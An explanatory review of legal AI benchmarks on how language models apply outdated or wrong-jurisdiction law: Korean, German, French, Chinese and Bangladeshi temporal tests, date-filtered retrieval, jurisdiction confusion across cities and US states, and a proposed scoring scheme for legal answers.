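### The same bias in Korean law

*CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) found a similar bias in models tested on South Korean law. One part of the benchmark gives a model a summary of a real judgment and a description of a later change in the law. The model then chooses among four combinations of dates for the offense and the trial. The correct combination is the one that would lead to a similar judgment.

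The table shows accuracy by which law governs the case. Guessing would score 25 percent.

| | Old law governs | New law governs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.3% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 49.3% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 20.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low reasoning | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3 30B, no reasoning | 6.0% | 56.0% |
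| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 48.0% | 58.0% |

Every model did worse when the old law governed. The models that scored 0 and 5 percent were far below chance, so they were consistently choosing dates that fell under the new law instead of guessing.

The benchmark has only 100 questions, and just eight concern amended statutes. Of the rest, 44 concern decisions that struck down a law as unconstitutional, and 48 concern changes in how courts interpret a law. The benchmark is therefore only partly comparable with TALD-Bench, which is about one large replacement of statutes.

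Reasoning helped much more in the Korean test than in TALD-Bench without a hint. Qwen3 30B gives the clearest comparison, because both studies used the same two versions of it. Reasoning raised its score on old-law questions from 6 to 48 percent in the Korean test and lowered it from 29 to 2 percent in the Chinese one. Much of this difference is probably due to the wording of the Korean questions, which describe the change in the law and ask about dates, so the model doesn't have to notice that timing matters. With the short hint, Qwen3 30B also did better on the Chinese cases with reasoning (35 percent) than without it (26 percent).

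## Retrieving the right version of a statute: German and French tests

The models that cited China's Civil Code for old disputes could usually recognize the earlier statutes too. An obvious remedy is to put the right text in the prompt. Two 2026 studies, one on German law and one on French tax law, found that this helps a lot if the software selects the text by date.

### 312 questions about German law

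Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested five models on six German statutes, including the Civil Code, the Code of Criminal Procedure and the Income Tax Act. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 697 questions from successive versions of the same provisions. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer accepted 312 of them and rejected, for example, those in which the amendment made no difference to the answer. The questions fall into three categories:

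- In 115 questions, the law changed after 1 November 2024, too late for the models' training data. A tenant objects by email to the termination of a lease in February 2025, for example. The objection is valid, because the Civil Code stopped requiring a signed letter on 1 January 2025.
- In 113 questions, an older version of one provision applies. In March 2017, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful, because the exception that now lets the police do this took effect on 24 August 2017.
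- In 84 questions, the answer depends on several provisions, at least one of them in an older version. A company loses €1.2 million through an auditor's negligence in March 2020. It can recover only €1 million, which was the limit then. The current limit is €1.5 million.

In questions from the last two categories, the date in the story is the only sign that an earlier version of the law applies.

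### Filtering the law by date

The retrieval system that Prior and colleagues built works in five steps:

1. A regular expression, which is a pattern for matching text, finds the date of the facts in the question.
2. The software discards every version of a provision that was not valid on that date.
3. The language model names the statute that the question concerns.
4. A search picks provisions from that statute. One variant takes the six passages closest in meaning to the question. The other shows the model the statute's table of contents and lets it choose.
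5. The model reads the full text of those provisions and answers.

For the blood sample, the second step leaves only one version of § 81a of the Code of Criminal Procedure, the one without the police exception. The model can't copy the current rule because the documents no longer include it.

The table gives the percentage of answers with a fully correct legal conclusion. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded them against the reference answers, and its grades agreed well with those of a legal expert on a sample of 192.

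| | No documents | Web search | Date filter, closest passages | Date filter, table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Law changed after the cutoff* | | | | |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 87% | 83% |
| *Older version, one provision* | | | | |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 40% | 50% | 44% |
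| *Older version, several provisions* | | | | |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 43% | 39% | 57% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 64% | 74% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27% | 30% | 39% | 45% |

Date-filtered retrieval did best in every row, and the two search methods performed about equally well. Even with the filter, DeepSeek scored well below the other two models on questions about older versions.

The share of correct conclusions overstates how well the models do, because many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer that a model can guess. Without documents, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion on 40 percent of the post-cutoff questions, but its reasoning was never fully correct, and it applied the right version of the law in only 14 percent of its answers. With the date filter, it applied the right version in about 74 percent.

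The scores without documents slightly understate what the models know, because the prompt told them to rely only on the legal texts provided, although there were none, and to decline if the information was insufficient. Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer 25 of the 113 single-provision questions and got 45 percent of the rest right.

The table also can't show how much of the improvement comes from the date filter, because the retrieval system has another advantage over web search, a clean collection of statutes. Prior and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running the same system without the filter on some of the questions. They report a substantial drop in accuracy but don't give its size.

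### Why web search helps unevenly

Web search greatly improved the Claude models' conclusions and slightly worsened those of ChatGPT-5.2. Part of the difference may come from the search tools. The Claude and ChatGPT models controlled whether to search and what to search for, while other software fetched Google snippets for DeepSeek. On questions about one older provision, Claude Opus 4.5 applied the right version 63 percent of the time with web search, compared with 15 percent for DeepSeek.

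Prior and colleagues also split the questions about older versions at 30 October 2014, the midpoint of the period covered. With web search, conclusions about the later facts scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those about the earlier facts. No other setting showed a significant difference, so the older questions were probably not much harder in themselves.

They attribute the gap to search engines, which favor fresh pages and so tend to return the current text of a statute. That is plausible, but they didn't count how many pages contained each version, so pages with the 2006 wording may just be rare. In either case, someone asking about an old event is more likely to get today's law.

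### Temporal misgrounding in French tax law

Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, call this error temporal misgrounding. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with retrieved documents.) The model retrieves and cites the version of a provision now in force when the question calls for an earlier or later one. The error is hard to notice because the citation is real. Article 219 of the French tax code set the standard rate of corporate tax at 33⅓ percent in 2018 and has set it at 25 percent since 2022. In their example, a model with the current text correctly cites Article 219 but gives 25 percent as the rate for 2018.

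The same name also covers some less common errors. A system may return a version that parliament has adopted but that is not yet in force. It may also pick the wrong version when asked for the text "before" a particular reform, or use only one version to answer a question that compares two.

Their benchmark, FiscalQA Pro, tests only for the basic error. It draws on 32,436 versions of articles from the tax code, its annexes and the code of tax procedure, with start dates from 1938 to 2031. The official Légifrance service supplies each version and the period during which it is valid. Article 81, on tax-exempt income, has 94 versions.

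Each of the 209 questions asks for a number, such as a threshold or a tariff on a given date. A program checks two things, the article number and the value:

coverage = (number of items correct) / 2

strict score = 1 if both are correct, otherwise 0

The strict score is the useful measure here. Coverage means little because 175 of the questions already contain the article number, and a model can get half marks by repeating it. Eleven models averaged 49.7 percent coverage without any documents.

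Cymbler and colleagues graded answers with a program because a language model acting as judge might share the bias being tested and accept today's value. The German study used a language model to grade legal conclusions, which are difficult to grade any other way, and reduced that risk by giving the model a reference answer.

The table gives the average strict score of the eleven models, which include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemma 3 27B.

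| What the model receives | Strict score |
|---|---|
| No documents | 3.0% |
| The right article in its current version | 2.7% |
| The right article in the version for the date | 99.1% |
| Five articles found by a search, each in the version for the date | 98.3% |

The first two scores are low by design. Cymbler and colleagues dropped any question that a model had answered correctly without documents in any of four attempts. They also checked that the correct value no longer appeared in the current text, and this held for all but one question. The 3 percent therefore doesn't show how often models correctly answer ordinary questions about old tax law.

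The last two rows are more informative. They show that a wide range of models can read the right number from the right text, and that a search can find that text. The search works because it only has to find the article, using three representative versions of each one. The software then looks up the version by date, so the search doesn't have to tell near-identical versions apart.

Most of the questions named the article, which made it easier to find than it would often be in practice. A tax lawyer might well name the article, but most taxpayers wouldn't. The search software is proprietary, so other researchers can't repeat the search, though they can check the answers it produced.

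The question set is small and uneven. Its 209 questions cover 33 articles, and 34 of the questions concern a single article. The first version of *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* tested four models on only 35 questions, and scores were lower, at 87 percent with the right version supplied and 83 percent with the search. Some of the improvement since then probably comes from fixing the software, which originally cut each article off after 6,000 characters and so removed the answer from some of the longer ones.

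The French scores are higher than the German ones largely because the French task is easier. In the French test, the model has to find a number printed in the text, while a German question about a lease or a blood sample requires it to apply the text to the facts of a case.

### When old and new text arrive together

Many collections don't record when each document was valid, so their search software can only favor newer documents. *HOH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a search engine containing both old and new Wikipedia articles, using questions about facts that had changed between monthly copies of the site.

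| Among the top five results | Current article | Outdated article |
|---|---|---|
| Date ignored | 87% | 88% |
| Newer documents ranked higher | 70% | 50% |

Favoring newer documents removed many outdated articles but also some current ones. This approach would do worse on the blood sample, because the older text applies.

They also gave models a correct passage together with one other passage. Llama 3.1 70B answered 93 percent of the questions correctly when the other passage was irrelevant and 83 percent when it was outdated. Qwen2.5 7B fell from 80 to 56 percent. Accuracy dropped even though the prompt gave the date of each passage and told the models to prefer the most recent information. The order of the passages also mattered. Llama did better with the newer passage first (90 against 75 percent), while Qwen did better with it last (70 against 42 percent).

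*Stale-Document Poisoning* considers only questions that a model first answers correctly without documents. It then adds an outdated document and counts how often the model abandons its correct answer. On medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 30 percent of its correct answers and Qwen2.5 7B 37 percent. The figures rose to 66 and 75 percent when the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge. These higher figures partly measure how well the models follow instructions, but developers of retrieval systems often write such instructions. On legal questions, four models given the instruction abandoned between 20 and 62 percent of their correct answers.

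Strong models are not immune. GPT-5.5 lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* includes an experiment that keeps the old document the same and changes only the date of the question. In 50 cases, the document still applied on the first date but not on the second. When the prompt gave only the dates, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B changed their answers correctly in 6 and 7 cases, respectively. When the prompt also included the date the old rule stopped applying, they did so in 50 and 47. A retrieval system should therefore give the model the date a provision stops applying as well as its text, since a publication date doesn't show whether anything has replaced the provision.

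### Documents that amend other documents

In the German and French collections, editors had already worked each amendment into the text. But the Bangladeshi customs documents that Sobhani and colleagues used are often separate amendments. A June 2013 order, for example, changes the 3 percent duty in a 2012 order to 2 percent. To find the duty on a given day, a model has to combine the orders itself.

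The retrieval system searches by meaning, with no date filter, and supplies at most ten clauses. The table compares this system with giving GPT-5.2 the right documents directly.

| Task | No documents | Retrieved clauses | Right documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a value in one named document | 42% | 88% | 87% |
| Find the value on a stated date | 46% | 67% | 75% |
| Find the value on an indirect date ("three years later") | 11% | 32% | 60% |
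| Put changes in order | 26% | 31% | 66% |

Retrieval worked as well as supplying the documents when one document contained the answer. It did much worse when the answer depended on a series of amendments, because the search often missed some of them. A date filter might help, but one that kept only the latest order might discard the earlier order that the latest one amends.

Some of the errors GPT-5.2 made when it had the right documents probably have nothing to do with versions, because the documents are hard to read. They mix Bengali and English in the same sentences, include long tariff tables, and give dates in two calendars.

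### Training a search agent to use dates

A date filter does nothing if the query contains no date. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, trained a model to include one. Their agent, LegalSearch-R1, is a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters that can search the web, open pages and query a collection of 16 Chinese statutes in all their versions. The query tool extracts any date, removes the versions that were not valid then, and ranks the remaining provisions in three ways, by exact keywords (*r*₁), by meaning (*r*₂) and by a standard word-matching formula (*r*₃). It combines the three ranks like this:

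score = 3/(60 + *r*₁) + 2/(60 + *r*₂) + 1/(60 + *r*₃)

A provision that comes first in all three rankings scores 6/61, or about 0.098. Keywords have the most weight, which suits questions that name an article.

The training used reinforcement learning on 3,584 legal questions. The agent was rewarded for a correct final answer in the required format, but not for mentioning a date. It still learned to include dates in its queries, and the number of queries with dates at each measurement rose from about 100 to more than 250 during training. On the main test, the agent wrote 502 such queries, compared with 97 to 227 for similar agents.

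Its best result was on reciting the text of an article as it stood in a given month. It scored 96.7 out of 100 for overlap with the official text, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 63.3 from memory. The gap is unsurprising because the smaller model could copy the text, while DeepSeek-V3.2 had to recall it. On the other six tasks in the main test, the two models' averages were almost the same, at 49.1 and 48.4. That is impressive for such a small model, but weak evidence that using dates improves legal reasoning in general.

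One example suggests the filter is less strict than it sounds. A couple had made three conflicting wills, one by hand in 2001, one before a notary in 2002 and one as an audio recording in 2004, the year they both died. The notarized will prevails under the old Succession Law, but the latest will prevails under the Civil Code. The agent correctly chose the notarized will. Fan and colleagues credit the filter with returning the old law instead of the Code. But in the transcript they print, a query for "2004 notarized will" returns both laws, even though the Code took effect in 2021. The agent had already read on the web that the rule had changed, and it chose the right law itself.

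### Where the blood-sample question can go wrong

The question about the blood sample of 3 March 2017 passes through every step of the German system, and each one can fail.

1. The software may extract the wrong date. Suppose the driver adds that the trial is on 10 October 2017. If the software uses that date, the filter keeps the new § 81a and removes the old one, and the model will probably answer that the order was lawful. This is a wrong condition, and a strict filter makes it worse, because the right text is no longer there for the model to find. If the driver writes "the week after Carnival", a simple pattern may find no date at all. In some disputes, as in the Chinese cases, deciding which date counts is itself a legal question.

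2. The model may name the wrong statute. The question mentions § 316 of the Criminal Code, which makes drunk driving an offense, but the rule about blood samples is in the Code of Criminal Procedure. A search of the Criminal Code would miss it.

3. The right version may be missing from the collection. Prior and colleagues took theirs from buzer.de, a privately run site, because Germany has no official machine-readable archive of old versions. If the site lacked the text from before August 2017, the filter would leave no § 81a for the model to read. A collection that holds only current law is more dangerous, since it would return a real § 81a with the wrong rule.

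4. The search may overlook the section. The driver doesn't know its number, so the search has to connect a story about a traffic stop with a provision on physical examinations. Questions that need several provisions give it more chances to miss one, which may be why ChatGPT-5.2 declined 20 of the 84 questions in that category when it received the closest passages. It was right on three-quarters of those it answered. Declining is a much better response to a missing document than guessing.

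5. The model may receive the right version and ignore it. It has probably learned the current rule, and the driver may repeat that rule in the question ("a friend says the police can decide this themselves"). As Sobhani and colleagues found with customs rules, a confident statement of the wrong version often outweighs the right text in the same prompt.

6. The model may accept the old text but misapply it. The 2017 version already let the police act without a judge if waiting would endanger the investigation. A model could wrongly apply that exception because alcohol leaves the blood, although a judge was available.

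All six failures can lead to the same wrong answer. To tell them apart, a developer has to record the date the software extracted and the versions the model received. The French benchmark records the versions. The search missed the right one for 2 of the 209 questions, which explains about half of the three or four errors that the average model made. The other errors occurred even though the search had found the right version. Prior and colleagues don't report how often the German system's search missed the right version, so its errors could have come from any of the six failures.

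## The same legal question asked in many jurisdictions

The German and French tests varied the date and kept the country fixed. Other researchers keep the legal problem fixed and vary the jurisdiction named in the question. A model can get Sydney's law wrong because it learned too little about the law there, which is a missing fact. It can also confuse jurisdictions and give a rule that belongs somewhere else, which is usually wrong selection. The two can occur together, since a model may use another place's rule when it hasn't learned the right one.

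### One problem, three cities

It is hard to compare a model's knowledge of two legal systems fairly. *LegalScope* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models and model settings on questions from law exams. The average score was 82.5 out of 100 on British questions, 74.0 on American, 65.7 on Australian and 60.2 on Chinese. The exams differ in format, topics and difficulty, so these scores don't show that the models know British law best. Questions drawn from each place's statutes would have the same problem, because the statutes differ in size and subject matter.

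*Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) uses a method from comparative law called functionalism, which starts with a practical problem and compares how each legal system solves it. For example, a landlord may keep a tenant's deposit in Los Angeles, London or Sydney, even if the relevant law has a different name in each city.

The researchers took 100 problems from r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum, with 25 each on housing, employment, family, and crime and traffic. They rewrote each one in a few neutral sentences and removed local clues such as "DMV". They then asked three models from late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to answer each question for each city, cite a law down to the subsection, and summarize that law.

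That produced 900 answers. Two lawyers looked up the cited provisions and gave each answer one of four labels:

- *Accurate*: the summary matches the cited provision in all essential respects.
- *Minor hallucination*: it matches in most respects. One answer correctly said that a Californian landlord has 21 days to return a deposit, but cited subsection (g)(1) instead of (h)(1).
- *Major hallucination*: anything worse. One answer about fleeing a trial in Sydney cited a section that actually concerns offenders whose parole has been revoked.
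- *No law*: the model replied that no written law applied.

On the answers that both lawyers labeled, their agreement was 0.66 out of 1 after correcting for chance. The table gives the share of answers with a hallucination.

| | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 45% | 55% | 61% |
| All topics, major only | 24% | 37% | 46% |
| Employment | 43% | 48% | 41% |
| Family | 43% | 55% | 56% |
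| Crime and traffic | 41% | 55% | 68% |
| Housing | 55% | 61% | 79% |

Developers have since replaced the models behind these rates, and there seems to be no published repeat with newer ones. The rates measure citations and summaries, not the advice itself, so an answer counted as a hallucination could still have given a tenant correct advice. Only 0.5 percent of the answers cited a law that did not exist. The usual error was citing the wrong section of a real law or summarizing the law incorrectly.

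The comparison between models is less reliable than the comparison between cities. In a quarter of its answers, Gemini replied that no law applied, and such answers count as free of hallucination. Gemini's error rate is 53 percent when they are included, close to GPT-4o's 52. Excluding them for both models raises the rates to 71 percent for Gemini and 54 percent for GPT-4o.

### Why Sydney did worst

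Curran and colleagues suggest that models are trained on less text about the law of smaller jurisdictions. California has 39 million people, while New South Wales, Sydney's state, has 8 million. But population can't be the whole explanation, because England and Wales have more people than California and London still had the higher error rate. Californian law may also be easier to cite, since the answers for Los Angeles cited only 37 different laws, compared with 78 for London. And r/legaladvice is largely an American forum, so problems taken from it may fit American law better even without the local vocabulary.

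The differences within Sydney are better evidence of thin coverage. Australian employment law is mostly federal, while each state has its own tenancy law. Answers that cited the federal Fair Work Act were wrong 39 percent of the time. All 32 answers that cited the New South Wales Residential Tenancies Act contained an error. Housing was the hardest topic everywhere, but its error rate exceeded employment's by 37 percentage points in Sydney and only 12 in Los Angeles.

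Confusion between jurisdictions could still have caused some of these errors. Victoria also has a Residential Tenancies Act, with different section numbers, so a model may have given a Victorian rule for a Sydney flat. The labels don't record whether a wrong summary would have been right in another jurisdiction.

The researchers also asked each question ten times and evaluated the most frequent reply. The more often a model repeated that reply word for word, the less often it was wrong. The rank correlation was −0.89 for all hallucinations and −0.94 for major ones. These figures compare ten levels of repetition with the error rate at each level, so they exaggerate how well repetition identifies a single bad answer. For GPT-4o alone, the correlation was only about −0.6. Repeated sampling is probably better at finding thin coverage than confusion, because a model that is guessing will vary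 its answers, while one that strongly associates a rule with the wrong place may give the same wrong answer every time.

### A larger gap between two data protection laws

Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, tested three free models on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. The models had to name the article on a given subject, such as sending data abroad. In July 2026, they were right 94 to 100 percent of the time for the GDPR. For the Saudi law, GPT-OSS-120B was right 7 percent of the time, Nemotron-3-Super-120B 13 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 percent, although Gemini answered far fewer questions. Asking in Arabic instead of English made no consistent difference.

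The errors suggest that the models had partly learned the Saudi law. Of the wrong citations on answerable questions, 40 percent were within three articles of the right one. The law has 43 articles, so a random wrong guess would come that close about one time in seven. The models also rated their confidence almost as high for fabricated citations as for correct answers, averaging 0.91 and 0.95.

Alrajeh tested whether models confuse Saudi law with the GDPR by asking which Saudi article grants rights that only the GDPR contains, such as the right to move personal data to another provider. None of the 15 responses gave the GDPR's article number, which is good evidence that the models weren't copying numbers from the European law. However, a model that names any Saudi article for such a right may have taken the right itself from European law. Across all questions about nonexistent Saudi provisions,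 the models cited an article in 48 percent of responses.

### Surveys of fifty states

American lawyers often need to know how one rule varies across all the states. For unemployment insurance, about six lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend roughly six months compiling the differences into a 200-page publication. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) turned the publication's tables into a benchmark called LaborBench. A typical question is whether a given state lets claimants have state income tax withheld from their benefits.

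The five models tested on the yes-or-no questions included GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Accuracy averaged 54 percent for the three tested without documents, all small or older models, and 66 percent with retrieval from the state codes. The published error rates imply that about 42 percent of the correct answers were "yes", so a program that always answered "no" would have scored about 58 percent, higher than the average without documents.

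Models had difficulty using the right law as well as finding it. In a hand-checked sample of 30 answers, the search found the relevant section in 93 percent of cases, but the model cited it in only 73 percent. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Flash correctly gave Colorado's threshold for counting as an employer as 20 days of employment, but gave the federal threshold as 20 weeks, although the two statutes have nearly the same wording.

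Retrieval helped some states much more than others. Hariri and Ho measured this with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true "yes" cases the model finds. F1 rose by 0.30 for Idaho and by 0.05 for California, and less populous states generally gained more (*r* = −0.40). Thin coverage of small states in the training data would produce this pattern, because documents help most where the model has the least information. But the correlation is weak, and Mississippi, a fairly small state, had the highest score without documents. With only a few dozen questions per state, some of the variation is probably due to chance.

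In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) ran 1,647 of these questions through two commercial products, Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI, and STARA, a research system that some of the researchers had helped develop. STARA keeps the structure of each state's code and adds definitions and cross-references to each provision before a language model judges whether the provision is relevant.

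| | Accuracy | True "yes" cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% |
| Best earlier retrieval system | 66% | 81% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% |
| STARA, corrected answer key | 92% | 89% |

Westlaw's product answered "yes" far too often. It accepts only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut the explanations that came with the questions, which may have lowered its accuracy. Lexis+ AI missed most of the instances where the correct answer was "yes". In a test of 24 questions, half of its answers changed when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty, and its accuracy rose from 66 to 83 percent.

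### Errors in the government's own survey

STARA answered "yes" 181 times where the answer key had "no". Afane and colleagues read the statutes and found that STARA was right in 135 of these cases. For example, the Department of Labor had listed ten states with programs that let unemployed people start a business while receiving benefits, and STARA found five more. For California, the survey gave financial hardship as the only ground for waiving repayment of benefits, but the statute also allows a waiver when the employer induced the overpayment.

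The corrected accuracy of 92 percent is not directly comparable with the commercial scores, because the researchers corrected the key only for STARA. They checked three questions for the other products and found that Lexis+ AI was right in 3 of 8 apparent false alarms and Westlaw AI in 5 of 47. A full correction would therefore probably not bring either close to STARA, and it could lower the score for Lexis+ AI, which may have answered "no" in many of the 135 cases. Nobody rechecked the cases in which STARA and the key both had "no", so omissions they shared remain in the key.

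Of STARA's 46 real false alarms, 44 were reasoning errors and two cited the wrong state's law. Confusion between states was rare, but STARA works through one state's code at a time, which leaves little opportunity for it. Many of the reasoning errors involved dates. For example, Michigan's code still contains a benefit formula for claims from before October 2000. STARA reported it, and the question hadn't specified whether expired rules counted.

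Questions about several jurisdictions can be harder for people too. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared ChatGPT, three legal research products and lawyers on 200 questions about US law. On the 14 questions that covered more than one jurisdiction, scores averaged 14 points lower, though ChatGPT's did not fall. Everyone had trouble with the only fifty-state question. One product timed out and another relied on a secondary source, while ChatGPT and the lawyers gave complete answers with too few authoritative citations.

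### Wrong options taken from another country's law

Multiple-choice questions can directly test whether a model confuses one jurisdiction's law with another's if one of the wrong options is the correct rule somewhere else. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses such options in a benchmark of 6,149 questions on China, California and Germany, covering 55 legal issues that arise in all three.

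In one example, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. In China, the contract may depend on a guardian's approval. In California, the minor may be able to cancel it. In Germany, the contract may need a parent's consent before or after the purchase. A question about Germany could therefore include California's rule as a wrong answer. Other wrong answers reverse the outcome or state a rule too broadly.

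The published results don't show how often models picked the swapped rule, but the overall error rate sets an upper limit. When a question named one jurisdiction, GPT-5.6 was wrong 0.4 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 1.7 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never, so these models chose another country's rule in fewer than 2 percent of cases. For Qwen3 8B, a much smaller model, the limit is 19.5 percent. It was wrong on 43 percent of the German questions and 5 percent of the Chinese ones. The gap could come from thin coverage of German law, confusion with Chinese law, or both.

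The selection of questions makes confusion between countries look rarer than it is. Yang and colleagues kept a question only if GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 all agreed on the answer and cited suitable law. That removed many of the questions on which strong models might confuse two countries. Two of those three models are also closely related to models in the test.

In a harder task, the model must match each jurisdiction to a conclusion from a pool. The table gives the share of correct answers.

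| | One jurisdiction | All three matched | China | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 86.9% | 91.8% | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 97.8% | 71.8% | 79.5% | 89.9% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 43.7% | 47.6% | 46.6% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 40.5% | 45.3% | 42.4% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 27.6% | 42.4% | 77.8% | 66.0% |

Yang and colleagues interpret the drop as a failure to connect each rule with its country. The last three columns suggest that this is only part of the explanation. A model that exchanges the Chinese and German rules gets those two places wrong but California right. If all the columns cover the same questions, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 2.8 wrong places out of three per failure. Since they made almost no errors on single jurisdictions, a problem with the task's format is at least as likely an explanation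 as legal confusion. Claude and Qwen3.7 Max averaged 1.3 wrong places per failure, so most of their failures weren't simple exchanges either.

Publishing which wrong option each model chose would largely show whether models confuse one jurisdiction's law with another's. A model that answers questions about German law at random will sometimes pick California's rule. Its errors show that it confuses the two only if it picks that rule more often than the other wrong options.

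### Scoring an answer when the jurisdiction is missing

Most legal benchmarks start from a known jurisdiction, as Wang and Suresh point out. People often leave it out, and models may then answer for a default country. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose a way to score such answers. They argue that a legal claim should count as reliable only if it has *warrant*, which depends on three things:

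*W*(*c*, *a*, *k*)

When a language model cites an authority for a legal claim, the authority must exist, support the claim, apply in the legal context, including the jurisdiction, be current on the relevant date, and have the legal force that the answer gives it. If the jurisdiction is unknown, nobody can check whether the authority applies.

One of their test questions comes from a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating and who asks how many days there are to file a claim. They score three possible replies:

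| Reply | Claim has warrant? | Suitable response? |
|---|---|---|
| "You generally have 30 days" | No | No |
| A refusal to discuss housing law | Yes | No |
| The deadline depends on the place and the date of notice; the reply offers general steps and asks for both | Yes | Yes |

The refusal contains no false deadline, but it withholds help that the model could safely give. A benchmark that only checked for false claims would score it as highly as the third reply.

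To score the response, annotators mark which of six acts are appropriate: answering, narrowing the claim, asking a question, warning, abstaining and correcting a false premise. They then compare these with what the model did. A model that states an unsupported deadline as settled law gets zero, and one that asks a useful question but also overclaims gets limited credit.

Errors in the claims themselves count according to the harm they could do:

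error = (total weight of claims without warrant) / (total weight of all claims)

Suppose a reply contains two correct background statements with a weight of 1 each and a wrong deadline with a weight of 3. The weighted error is 3/5, or 60 percent, although only one of the three claims is wrong. Different weights can change which model scores better, so Taranukhin and Shwartz want designers to fix the weights in advance and report how much the results depend on them.

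The proposal remains largely untested. Its pilot used 18 answers, all written by hand, to show that the labels can separate good answers from bad ones, and did not score any model. A first benchmark of 250 questions would take an estimated 125 to 250 hours of expert work.

Their labels would also help identify confusion between jurisdictions. A real authority that doesn't apply in the user's jurisdiction, such as a Californian court order in a British Columbia housing case, is labelled "out of scope", while a nonexistent authority gets a different label. But if a model answers a question about New South Wales with Victoria's tenancy rule and cites the New South Wales act for it, the cited act is in scope but doesn't support the claim. An annotator would have to compare the claim with Victorian law as well to recognize the error as confusion between jurisdictions.
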